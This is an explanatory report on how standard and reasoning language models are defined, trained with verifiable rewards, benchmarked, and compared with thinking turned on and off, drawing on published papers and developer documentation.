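# Standard Language Models and Reasoning Models on Multi-Step Tasks: How the Classes Are Defined and Why They Fail Differently

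## What is a reasoning trace, and what is a multi-step task?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it continues with something that reads like an answer. Since late 2024, the people who build and test these models have sorted them into two classes. A standard model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes out its working, which is often much longer than the answer. The reasoning trace is this working, meaning the text the model generates before its final answer, whether or not the user can see it.

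"Reasoning" is a label for this way of producing text. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns readers not to expect the models to literally reason as humans do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled", and researchers still disagree about which models belong in the class. They disagree much less about the mechanics of the trace.

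### One token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. To produce the next token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and sends them through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. This arithmetic uses the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The top layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then adds it to the text. It then runs the layers again with the new token included in the input.

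Each pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the last digit of a long sum. But whatever the model has already written is available to later passes, just as the user's question is. An intermediate result on the page can therefore serve as scratch paper. (How much this adds to what a model can compute is a theoretical question with a literature of its own.)

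### The same sum, three ways

In an invented problem, a shopper has 80 dollars. She buys a lamp for 18, two mugs at 7 each and a book for 13, and then returns the lamp for a full refund. How much money does she have left?

If the prompt asks for only the number, a standard model has to produce it in the next token or two. It must do one multiplication, three subtractions and an addition, or some shortcut through them, inside its layers without writing out any steps. A current model will generally get the right answer, 53, on a problem this small. A weak one might leave out the refund and write 35, and the user would have no working to check for the error.

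Now suppose the prompt also asks for the steps. The same model, with the same weights, writes that 80 minus 18 is 62, that the mugs cost 14 and leave 48, that the book leaves 35, and that the refund brings the total to 53. Each operation is now a small task because its inputs are already in the text. But if the model writes that the mugs cost 7, everything after that can follow correctly from the mistake (55, then 42, then 60), and the user gets a wrong answer with steps that look orderly.

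A reasoning model can make the same mistake, but its trace often continues with a check. After reaching 60, the model might work out the answer another way. The shopper keeps only the mugs and the book, which cost 14 and 13, so she has spent 27 and should have 53 left. Because the two results disagree, the model goes back over the steps, finds that it counted one mug instead of two, and answers 53.

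Real traces can include corrections and restarts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its reasoning model o1, describes a model that "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try a different approach when the current one fails. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, prints part of a trace about an equation with nested square roots. Partway through the algebra, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation.

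Users of commercial models rarely see the raw trace. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* says that customers can get at most a summary of the trace, written by a different model, and that many of the company's models return no trace text unless the customer asks for it. Customers still pay for the full trace. In a sample bill from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 tokens the model generated were reasoning tokens, the units of text that make up the trace.

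### How training produces long traces

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The text contains many worked solutions, so this training is enough for the model to imitate them. It learns to write long, self-correcting traces mostly in a later stage of training.

The usual method at that stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Developers collect problems whose answers a simple program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several complete attempts at each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the weights to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and scored each by subtracting the group's average reward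 from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and the attempts differ in nothing else, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a rare success has a large effect on the weights. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The program grades only the final answer, not the steps leading to it.

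DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers that let software separate the trace from the answer. Raschka describes these markers as cosmetic, and a model trained without them would probably do about as well.

The clearest test of the method is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with these rewards alone, without first showing it worked solutions to copy. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. A reward for correct answers was therefore enough to produce long traces that included checking. But the traces were unpleasant to read, with English and Chinese mixed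 within a single trace. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added example traces in a more conversational style, a reward for keeping to one language, and further rounds of training.

### From a prompting trick to a default

Having a model write out its steps is an older idea than reasoning models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used standard language models and changed only the prompt, placing a few worked examples, usually eight, before the question. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only the answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and got the correct answer, 9.

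The change more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The gain was tiny or negative on problems that need a single operation. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough without worked examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records. Chain-of-thought prompting now means asking any model, in the prompt, to write its steps before it answers, with or without worked examples.

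OpenAI trained o1, announced on 12 September 2024, to write out intermediate steps without being prompted to. On the 2024 AIME exams, OpenAI reported an average of 12% for its standard model GPT-4o and 74% for o1, with one attempt per problem. The company did not publish its training method or the raw traces. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a training method and publicly downloadable model weights, both of which other developers could build on.

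These early reasoning models were separate products from the standard models. Hybrid models, in which one set of weights can run with thinking on or off, arrived in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February as "the very same model" in both settings, with an optional limit on how long it could think. The developers of Qwen3, another hybrid, trained it on a mix of examples with traces and examples with empty traces. Raschka explains that to turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty trace at the start of the response, and the model continues directly with the answer.

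In 2026, models increasingly controlled whether they produced a reasoning trace and how long it was. Anthropic introduced what it calls adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, according to CallSphere's *Claude's Adaptive Thinking Lets AI Decide When Deep Reasoning Is Worth It*. The model may answer a simple factual question without a trace but produce a long one for a multi-step mathematics problem. The user can still influence the amount of reasoning through an effort setting. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar default for its models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

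Users can no longer turn off reasoning in some of the newest models. As of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's developer guide, and Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that always run in adaptive mode. "Standard model" therefore increasingly means an older model, or a hybrid with thinking off. This makes the two classes harder to compare, because a gap between an old standard model and a new reasoning model may come as much from other improvements made in the years between them as from the trace.

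### Multi-step tasks and how to score them

A multi-step task is one whose answer needs a sequence of operations, each using the result of earlier ones. One example in Anthropic's documentation is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, then divides 147 by 21 and gets no remainder, so the answer is 21. It cannot start the second division until it has the first remainder. Naming the capitals of ten countries is not a multi-step task in this sense, because none of the ten operations depends on another, and a mistake about one capital does not affect the other answers.

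The number of steps in a task depends on the method used to solve it. A solver who notices that the lamp in the shopping problem cancels out needs three operations instead of five. Evaluators usually count the steps of a reference method, but a model may use a different one.

Evaluators can make many multi-step tasks as long as they like. In one that Wei and colleagues used, a coin starts heads up, each person on a list either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The list can have two names or fifty without changing the rules. An accuracy curve plots accuracy against the length or difficulty of the task. It is more informative than a single score because two models that tie on short lists may differ on long ones. The floor of the curve is the accuracy a model would get by guessing, which depends on the task. The coin question has only two possible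 answers, so a model that has completely lost track will still be right about half the time. If the answer is a large number or a long list of moves, guessing scores close to zero.

Long traces can make test results misleading. Every response has a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, and providers generally count both the trace and the answer toward it. OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and advises developers who are starting out to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of trace and answer. A model that uses up its budget before finishing the trace may return nothing, and a test will normally mark an empty response as wrong. A budget that is ample for a standard model can therefore make a reasoning model appear unable to do a task when it only ran out of tokens. The budget also matters in training. Late in the R1-Zero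 run, DeepSeek doubled the budget from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and response length and accuracy both jumped.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Because generation usually involves random sampling, the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94, since the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.75^10, or roughly 0.06.

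In practice evaluators do not know the true success rate and have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and counted the number c that passed the tests. They then calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the formula with 50 correct attempts out of 200 and gives a pass@10 of about 0.94. Worked through exactly, the formula gives 0.948. The small difference arises because 0.94 comes from the shortcut of raising the observed failure rate to the tenth power, which Chen and colleagues show to be biased.

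The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be large. Chen and colleagues' code-writing model Codex, a standard model of 2021, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. But a user would get the pass@100 result only if someone could pick out the correct attempt. An improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to choose among 100 attempts, but 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token.

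## How do researchers decide which models count as reasoning models?

Evaluators classify a model as standard or reasoning by one of four criteria: the text a user can see, the number of tokens billed, how the model was trained, or what the developer calls the model or setting. DeepSeek-R1 falls in the same class by all four, but the criteria often conflict for the commercial models of late 2026. The choice of criterion matters because some evaluators test the two classes under different conditions.

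### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is a visible reasoning trace. Raschka defines a reasoning model as "a model that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace", which anyone can check by reading the output. But this criterion includes standard models when a user asks them to show their working, and it excludes models whose developers hide the trace.

Researchers can use a count of reasoning tokens when a model's reasoning trace is hidden. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these models "use internal reasoning tokens before producing a response". Customers cannot read the tokens, but every response comes with a usage record that includes their number. Google reports a similar count for its Gemini models.

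The count measures how much text the model generated, not what the text was for. In another of OpenAI's samples, the model produced a trace for "What is the capital of France?", a question with no steps to work through. In the summary of that trace, the model notes that this is a well-known fact and plans a brief reply.

Other people classify models by how they were trained. Raschka writes in the same article that "most of today's LLMs are effectively reasoning models", because their developers trained them with some form of the verifiable-reward method used for R1. This definition differs from the one based on output because a model can meet it while answering in a single word. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, since companies that sell access to their models seldom publish the full training procedure. Outsiders mostly infer the training from the traces and token counts.

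The last criterion is the developer's label, or the setting the customer has chosen. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers who use OpenAI models through Microsoft, lists GPT-5.1 with a default effort of `none`, "which does not perform reasoning". By this criterion, GPT-5.1 is a standard model by default and becomes a reasoning model when the customer raises the effort setting.

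Part of the problem is that these criteria classify different things. Visible traces and token counts classify individual responses, training classifies sets of weights, and settings classify requests. The same weights can produce both reasoning and standard responses.

### Six cases under the four criteria

Five of the six cases in the table below are ordinary language models. The sixth is a latent reasoning model, which does its intermediate work in lists of numbers inside the network without putting it into words. In Coconut, an experimental design that researchers at Meta and elsewhere described in 2024, the model goes through several passes without choosing a token. On each of these passes, it feeds the output of its top layer straight back in as the next input, and then it starts to write.

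| Case | Visible trace? | Reasoning tokens reported? | Trained to write long traces? | Labelled or set as reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, asked to show its steps | Yes, inside the answer | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes, if the host counts them | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 at default effort, with its trace hidden | No, a summary at most | Yes | Presumably | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, answering an easy question at once | No | None spent | Presumably | Yes |
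| Qwen3 with thinking off | No separate trace | No | Yes | No |
| Coconut, a latent reasoning model | No | No | Partly: its training starts from written steps and then replaces them | Yes |

Only R1 gets a yes in every column. DeepSeek-V3 would get a no in every column if the user asked for only the answer. These two original DeepSeek products are therefore easy to classify, but nearly all later models are harder.

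DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 show how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a researcher gives both models the coin problem with fifty names, asks V3 to write out its steps, and runs Qwen3 with thinking off. V3 writes fifty lines of working and Qwen3 replies with one word. Going by visible traces, V3 is the reasoning model in this comparison. Going by training, it is Qwen3. If V3 scores higher, the researcher could report a win for either class. (Qwen3 might also write some steps into its answer although thinking is off, which is thinking leakage.)

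Claude Opus 5.5 can work as a reasoning model on one question and as a standard model on the next. When it skips the trace on a simple request, the response has no thinking block, the part that holds the trace. An accuracy figure for Opus 5.5 as a reasoning model can therefore include many answers it gave without a trace. The wording of a request can also affect whether the model produces one. Anthropic tells developers that adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message discourages the model from thinking on that turn.

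Hidden traces have made the visible-trace criterion close to useless for commercial models. Anthropic gives customers only an encrypted copy of the trace and, in some cases, a readable summary. The customer's software can send the encrypted copy back to the model in later turns but cannot read it. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to write their internal reasoning into the answer. Google attaches an encrypted signature to each step of thinking, "even when the model performs minimal reasoning", and the readable summary beside it may be empty, so a signature is weak evidence that the model did much reasoning. For these models, an evaluator has to rely on the provider's token count or label.

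Latent models are the borderline class. They do extra computation before answering, as reasoning models do, but they produce no text to read or reasoning tokens to count, so an outsider could establish what they do only by examining the network itself. Whether to count them as reasoning models depends on the research question. A study of extra computation should include them, but a study of what written steps contribute should not.

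### What the tags around a trace do

Many models with downloadable weights put their traces between two tags, like the markers that DeepSeek rewarded when it trained R1. These tags only mark the trace for software, so their presence doesn't show that a model is a reasoning model. Raschka notes that another pair of strings would work just as well.

Developers can also use the tags to limit the length of a trace. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, lets them set a budget. If the model nears the limit without closing its trace, the software inserts the closing tag and the model then writes its answer.

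An empty pair of tags turns thinking off in Qwen3 because the model was trained on examples with empty traces. Those examples also taught it to respond to `/no_think`, an instruction typed in the user's message. Both cues work because the model has seen what follows them, so there is no particular reason to expect a model trained without such examples to react to the tags.

Raschka's view that a model would do about as well without the tags is a judgment he hasn't tested. But it fits the prompting experiments of Wei and colleagues, in which standard models did better when they wrote out steps, years before these tags were in use.

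### The label changes the test

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index with different settings for reasoning and non-reasoning models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, non-reasoning models run at a temperature of 0 and can generate at most 16,384 tokens. Reasoning models run at a temperature of 0.6, unless their developer recommends another value, and can generate as many tokens as the developer allows.

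Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the program always takes the most probable token. At 1, it draws according to the model's own probabilities, and values in between make the likelier tokens more likely still. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 66% and 34%, because the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^(1/0.6), or about 1.97 to 1. The program would still pick the less likely token about one time in three, which it would never do at temperature 0.

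OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's maximum output as 128,000 tokens, nearly eight times the 16,384-token cap for a non-reasoning model. The difference doesn't matter on questions with short answers, since a standard model rarely needs that many tokens to give one, but it could decide the result on long multi-step tasks. If a puzzle's solution takes 2,000 moves and each move takes ten tokens to write, the full answer needs 20,000 tokens. A model in the non-reasoning class would then fail even if it got every move right. A hybrid model with thinking off could fail for this reason if the evaluator labelled it non-reasoning.

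Artificial Analysis also lists among its principles that it tests all models "under identical conditions", with consistent temperature settings. Taken literally, this conflicts with using different settings for each class, but there are good reasons for the difference. A cap of 16,384 tokens would cut off many reasoning traces before the answer, and DeepSeek reported in its account of R1 that always taking the most likely token made long outputs more repetitive. Each class probably gets conditions that suit it, but some of the gap between the classes then comes from the conditions, and the published scores do not show how much. An evaluator could measure this effect with little extra testing by running a few hybrid models with thinking off under both sets of rules.

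The temperature half of the rule also applies to fewer models now. Recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must leave temperature out of their requests unless the reasoning effort is `none`. People outside these companies therefore cannot run such models at 0.6 while they reason, or at 0 for a direct comparison.

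Artificial Analysis handles length differently in its speed tests. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* keeps the two temperatures but sets a general limit of 65,536 tokens, which rises to 128,000 for services that "often reason longer". The limit therefore depends partly on a model's observed behavior and not only on its label. The company also counts reasoning tokens whether or not the provider returns their text. If the provider reports no token count, the company counts the text it receives, which would leave out a hidden trace.

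### Which models can still answer without a trace?

The option to turn thinking off in a hybrid model is valuable to researchers because it gives them the closest thing to a standard model with the same weights as a reasoning model. The table shows which models had this option in late 2026, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on Microsoft's page for GPT-5.1.

| Developer | Thinking can be off | Partly or nearly off | No off setting |
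|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5, Haiku 4.5; Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, but only at low, medium or high effort | Claude Sonnet 5.5, at low, medium or high effort | Claude Opus 5.5; Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 5.5 and 5.6; GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Terra | | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Gemini 3, 3.5 and 3.6 Flash; 3.1 and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; 3.7 and 3.8 Flash; Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen |

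Developers differ in how they let customers turn reasoning off. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, customers set effort to `none`, the lowest level on a scale that continues through `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`. Anthropic has separate controls for thinking and for effort, which governs how much work goes into the whole response. A customer can therefore run Claude Opus 5 at high effort with thinking off, but turning thinking off at `xhigh` or `max` returns an error.

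The middle column contains the awkward cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the ordinary off setting but accepts one that removes the thinking before the answer. With that setting, the model can still write progress notes between calls to tools such as a search engine or a file editor. The notes are for the person watching, but they arrive in the same kind of block as a trace, so a researcher who counts blocks would mistake them for reasoning. Google has a `minimal` level for some Gemini 3 models but cautions that it "does not guarantee that thinking is off", because the model may still reason briefly on complex tasks, where a researcher would most want it off. Google does not offer `minimal` on Gemini 4 models, whose lowest level is `low`.

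OpenAI has changed more than once whether its models support `none` as a reasoning effort setting. According to Microsoft, models before GPT-5.1 did not support it, and it became the default in GPT-5.1. OpenAI then dropped it in GPT-6 Astra. Within the Sol line, GPT-6 Sol accepts `none`, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not.

None of the three companies lets users turn off thinking in its newest top model. Anthropic and OpenAI still allow it in some of their smaller current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Researchers can therefore compare thinking on and thinking off with the same weights only on smaller or older models. For the strongest models, the closest substitute is the lowest effort level. Anthropic says Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at the `low` level, so a test at that level would probably produce a mix of direct answers to the easy questions and short traces for the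 hard ones.

### Two classes or a scale of effort?

Researchers could drop the two classes and place every model on a scale of reasoning effort, as developers have mostly done in their products. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, accepts any effort value between 0 and 1.

Inkling's training shows what such a value means. Raschka reconstructs the reward roughly as

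reward = score for the answer − λ(e) × number of tokens

where e is the requested effort and λ(e) is a price per token that falls as the effort rises. The lab has not published the exact formula or its prices, so take invented ones. Say a correct answer earns 1 point and low effort costs 0.0001 per token. Another 2,000 tokens of trace then cost 0.2, which pays off only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. At a high-effort price of 0.00001, the same tokens cost 0.02, and a gain of just over 2 points is enough. The model learns to keep writing for as long as the extra text is worth its price.

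The best argument for the scale is that results vary so much along it. In data from Artificial Analysis that Raschka discusses, a smaller GPT-5.6 model at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at low effort. Both would count as "reasoning models", so the label would hide the difference in effort that affected the results. Raising the effort setting on OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models also lengthens their responses and raises their accuracy.

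A chart with `low`, `medium` and `high` effort on its axis cannot reliably compare two companies' models, because effort levels are not standardized. `High` is the top level on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Claude and GPT-6 Astra have two levels above it. Even on one model, the level influences how much the model reasons but does not fix the amount, so two questions at the same level can get traces of very different lengths. The number of reasoning tokens is a better axis, although one model may accomplish more per token than another.

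There is also a case for keeping two classes. Going from no trace to a short one may be a different kind of change from going from a short trace to a long one, because without written steps the model has to do all the intermediate work inside its layers. A model's position on the scale depends on its training too, so a user cannot move DeepSeek-V3 to R1's position just by asking. DeepSeek V4's Think Max setting, for example, adds an instruction to reason with maximum effort and no shortcuts. Raschka points out that the same instruction would not have the same effect on an arbitrary model, because DeepSeek trained V4 with a longer context window and a milder length penalty for that mode. The two classes may also structure their text differently, in ways a token count would not measure. Finally, most results from 2024 and 2025 are reported by class, often without the token counts needed to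 place them on a scale.

The two-class scheme still works for those older results, and for a hybrid model tested with thinking on and then off. It works badly for adaptive models, for which evaluators need to record the setting and the number of reasoning tokens used on each question. Suppose an adaptive model answers 500 questions, 200 of them without a trace, and gets 80% right overall. It might have answered 190 of those 200 correctly (95%), but only 210 of the 300 for which it wrote a trace (70%). An evaluator who saved only the label "reasoning model" and the overall score could not tell that there were two groups. The difference between the groups would not show that traces do harm, since the model presumably wrote them for the harder questions.

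## How does the same model behave with thinking on and off?

An evaluator can run every question through a hybrid model twice, once with thinking on and once with thinking off. Comparing the two runs is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on reasoning traces, though the off setting doesn't turn thinking off completely.

### How four tokens turn thinking off

Alibaba published the prompt template for Qwen3, its 2025 hybrid family, so anyone can see how the software inserts the empty trace that turns thinking off. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count four added tokens: the opening tag, a blank line, the closing tag and another blank line.

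The whole network still runs with thinking off, and the four tokens of the empty trace can influence the response only through attention, the operation by which each layer draws on earlier text. A layer has several attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently. Zhu and colleagues measured how much attention each of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B gave the empty trace. About 90% gave it less than 1% of their attention, and only a handful gave it 10% or more.

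The researchers then stopped some heads from attending to the four tokens while the model read a fixed text. Blocking the 5% of heads that attended most to the empty trace closed 72% of the gap between the model's next-token predictions and those it makes with thinking on. Blocking a random 5% closed 3% of the gap. The model's off mode therefore depends mostly on a few dozen heads, which have to keep attending to the four tokens throughout the answer.

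### What stays the same, and what a mixed comparison hides

The two settings share everything the model learned in training, including its knowledge of mathematics, whereas two separately trained models can differ greatly in what they have learned. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B in both settings alongside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a slightly smaller standard model from the previous generation. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the older model got 60% right, while Qwen3-8B got 83% with thinking off and 93% with thinking on.

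The new reasoning model thus scored 33 percentage points higher than the old standard model, but it was still 23 points ahead when both answered without a trace. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the old model scored 7%, and the new model scored 24% without a trace and 63% with one, so the trace accounts for most of the gap (39 points of 57). The trace's share of the gap depends on the test, and a comparison across generations can't isolate it.

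### Scores and token use in 2026

The fullest recent set of on/off scores is in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on a hybrid family with one off setting and two levels of thinking. These are the percentages for the larger model, V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Task | Off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
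| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice academic questions | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |

Raising the thinking setting from off to High adds 62 points in competition mathematics and about one point on short factual questions. The small gain on SWE-bench is more surprising, because fixing software takes many steps. The gain is probably small because the model uses tools there, for up to 500 rounds, and gets the result of each command before issuing the next. Intermediate results therefore enter its context whether or not it writes a reasoning trace.

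V4-Pro's 31.7% on the HMMT problems with thinking off is a score for chain-of-thought prompting in a small context window. DeepSeek added "Please reason step by step" to the mathematics questions in this mode and set the window, which has to hold the question and the whole response, to 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 at High and 384,000 at Max. An immediate answer might well score lower, and a bigger window might raise the score. This setup may also explain why the smaller V4-Flash beats V4-Pro on the same problems with thinking off, 40.8% to 31.7%, although Pro is ahead with thinking on. The two models may differ in how much working they write into their answers, or in how often they reach the token limit, but the report doesn't establish the cause.

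DeepSeek's table has no token counts to go with the scores, but Artificial Analysis publishes them for its Intelligence Index. According to Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which republishes the company's data, V4-Pro scored 39 with thinking off and generated 14 million tokens over the whole index. At High effort it scored 47 and generated 100 million, according to the companion page *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, High Effort)* (2026). That is seven times as much text for eight more points. An older pair, from late 2025, has a wider spread. In *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter gives Gemini 3 Flash a score of 71 with 160 million tokens when reasoning, and 55 with 7.4 million when not. (The index has changed since, so the 2025 scores can't be set beside the 2026 ones.)

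The effort setting can also make a large difference. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. The model's output grew about eightfold from low to max effort, and its rating rose by 407 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer the max-effort work to the low-effort work about nine times in ten.

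The "on" setting is not uniform either. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five hybrid models 100 moral dilemmas on light thinking settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question, a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Thinking changed the majority answer on only 1% of the dilemmas for Claude and 9% for Qwen3.5. Thinking can also leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. In tests of character-level tasks, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Gemma4-31B scored nearly the same in both settings on four tasks it had almost mastered, and that Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off in one condition.

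### An empty trace in a model that always thinks

Qwen3 was trained on examples with empty traces. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) tried the same method on a model without that training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's outputs. They began its response with a one-sentence fake trace, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and let it continue from there. *AdaptThink* (2025) later made the trace completely empty by forcing the model to begin with the closing tag.

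Removing the trace hurt performance less than people expected. On two benchmarks of formal theorem proving, the model did about as well without the trace as with it, using less than a third of the tokens. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, it did worse without the trace when given one attempt per problem. The gap narrowed as the researchers allowed more attempts, and at the largest number they tried, up to 64, the model did equally well with and without the trace on every benchmark.

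Ma and colleagues also compared the settings at equal length. They fixed a token budget, and when the model reached it, their software closed any open trace and made the model state a final answer. With a budget of 700 tokens on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, which are easier than AIME, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it, probably because 700 tokens is enough for a short solution but cuts off a long trace before the model has settled on an answer. At around 3,500 tokens, the model again scored higher with thinking on a single attempt, but two attempts without thinking were enough to reverse the order.

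Skipping the trace can be better for a user with a small budget, or one with a program that can pick out the right answer from many. With a proof checker choosing the answers, the researchers got better results without the trace than with it, in a seventh of the time and with a quarter of the tokens. For a user who wants one answer and can wait, the trace still helped on most benchmarks.

Even when it bypassed the trace, the reasoning model did much better than a standard model on the AIME and programming problems. Ma and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture. In this experiment, "without thinking" means that the model went directly to a worked solution. It still wrote down its steps, and it had learned how to write them from R1.

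### How far off is off?

Wang and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024, a geometry problem about a triangle inside a circle. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B works out a length of 100/13 and correctly answers 113, the sum of the two numbers. With thinking off, it starts a numbered solution, writes "Wait — this is not correct" partway through, and ends with the wrong answer, 51. This is thinking leakage, in which the trace is empty but the model checks its work in the answer instead.

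The researchers had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, check the thinking-off answers of three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks for reasoning. It classified between 92% and 100% of them as containing reasoning. That figure is probably less striking than it sounds, because the judge counted any chain of steps, and any decent solution to a mathematics problem has one. Counting words such as "wait" and "hmm" is a stricter test. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B produced 646 of them with thinking off and 83,703 with thinking on, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced none.

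A better test is to make the comparison models oneself. Wang and colleagues trained three models from one Qwen2.5-7B starting point, with 80,000 examples each. One saw only examples with traces, one saw only direct answers, and the hybrid saw a mixture of about five to four. On MATH500 they came out as follows:

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Average tokens | "Wait" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
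| Traces only | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Hybrid, thinking on | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Hybrid, thinking off | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Direct answers only | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |

With thinking on, the hybrid matched the model trained only on traces. With thinking off, it wrote seven times as much as the model trained only on direct answers and scored 24 points higher. Some of those points may be real improvement, because the hybrid was also trained on thousands of R1's traces and could have learned mathematics from them. But its output with thinking off still contained 64,622 hesitation words, so it had clearly not stopped deliberating.

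On AIME 2024 the same hybrid hardly leaked. With thinking off, it averaged 854 tokens, used one hesitation word in the whole test, and scored 5%, against 2% for the direct-answer model. Leakage therefore varies by benchmark, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it. It also depends on training. Wang and colleagues cut the hybrid's thinking-off answers on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and its hesitation words from 5,917 to 522, without losing accuracy. They did this by using more data, a larger share of direct answers, different questions for the two modes, and a first phase of training on traces alone.

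In a later paper, *Path-Lock Expert*, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed the network itself by giving each layer two copies of its feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others. The model uses one copy with thinking on and the other with thinking off, and an instruction in the prompt selects which one to use for the entire response. The two modes share the attention heads and everything else. The separation is meant to stop training on traces from overwriting the weights that produce direct answers.

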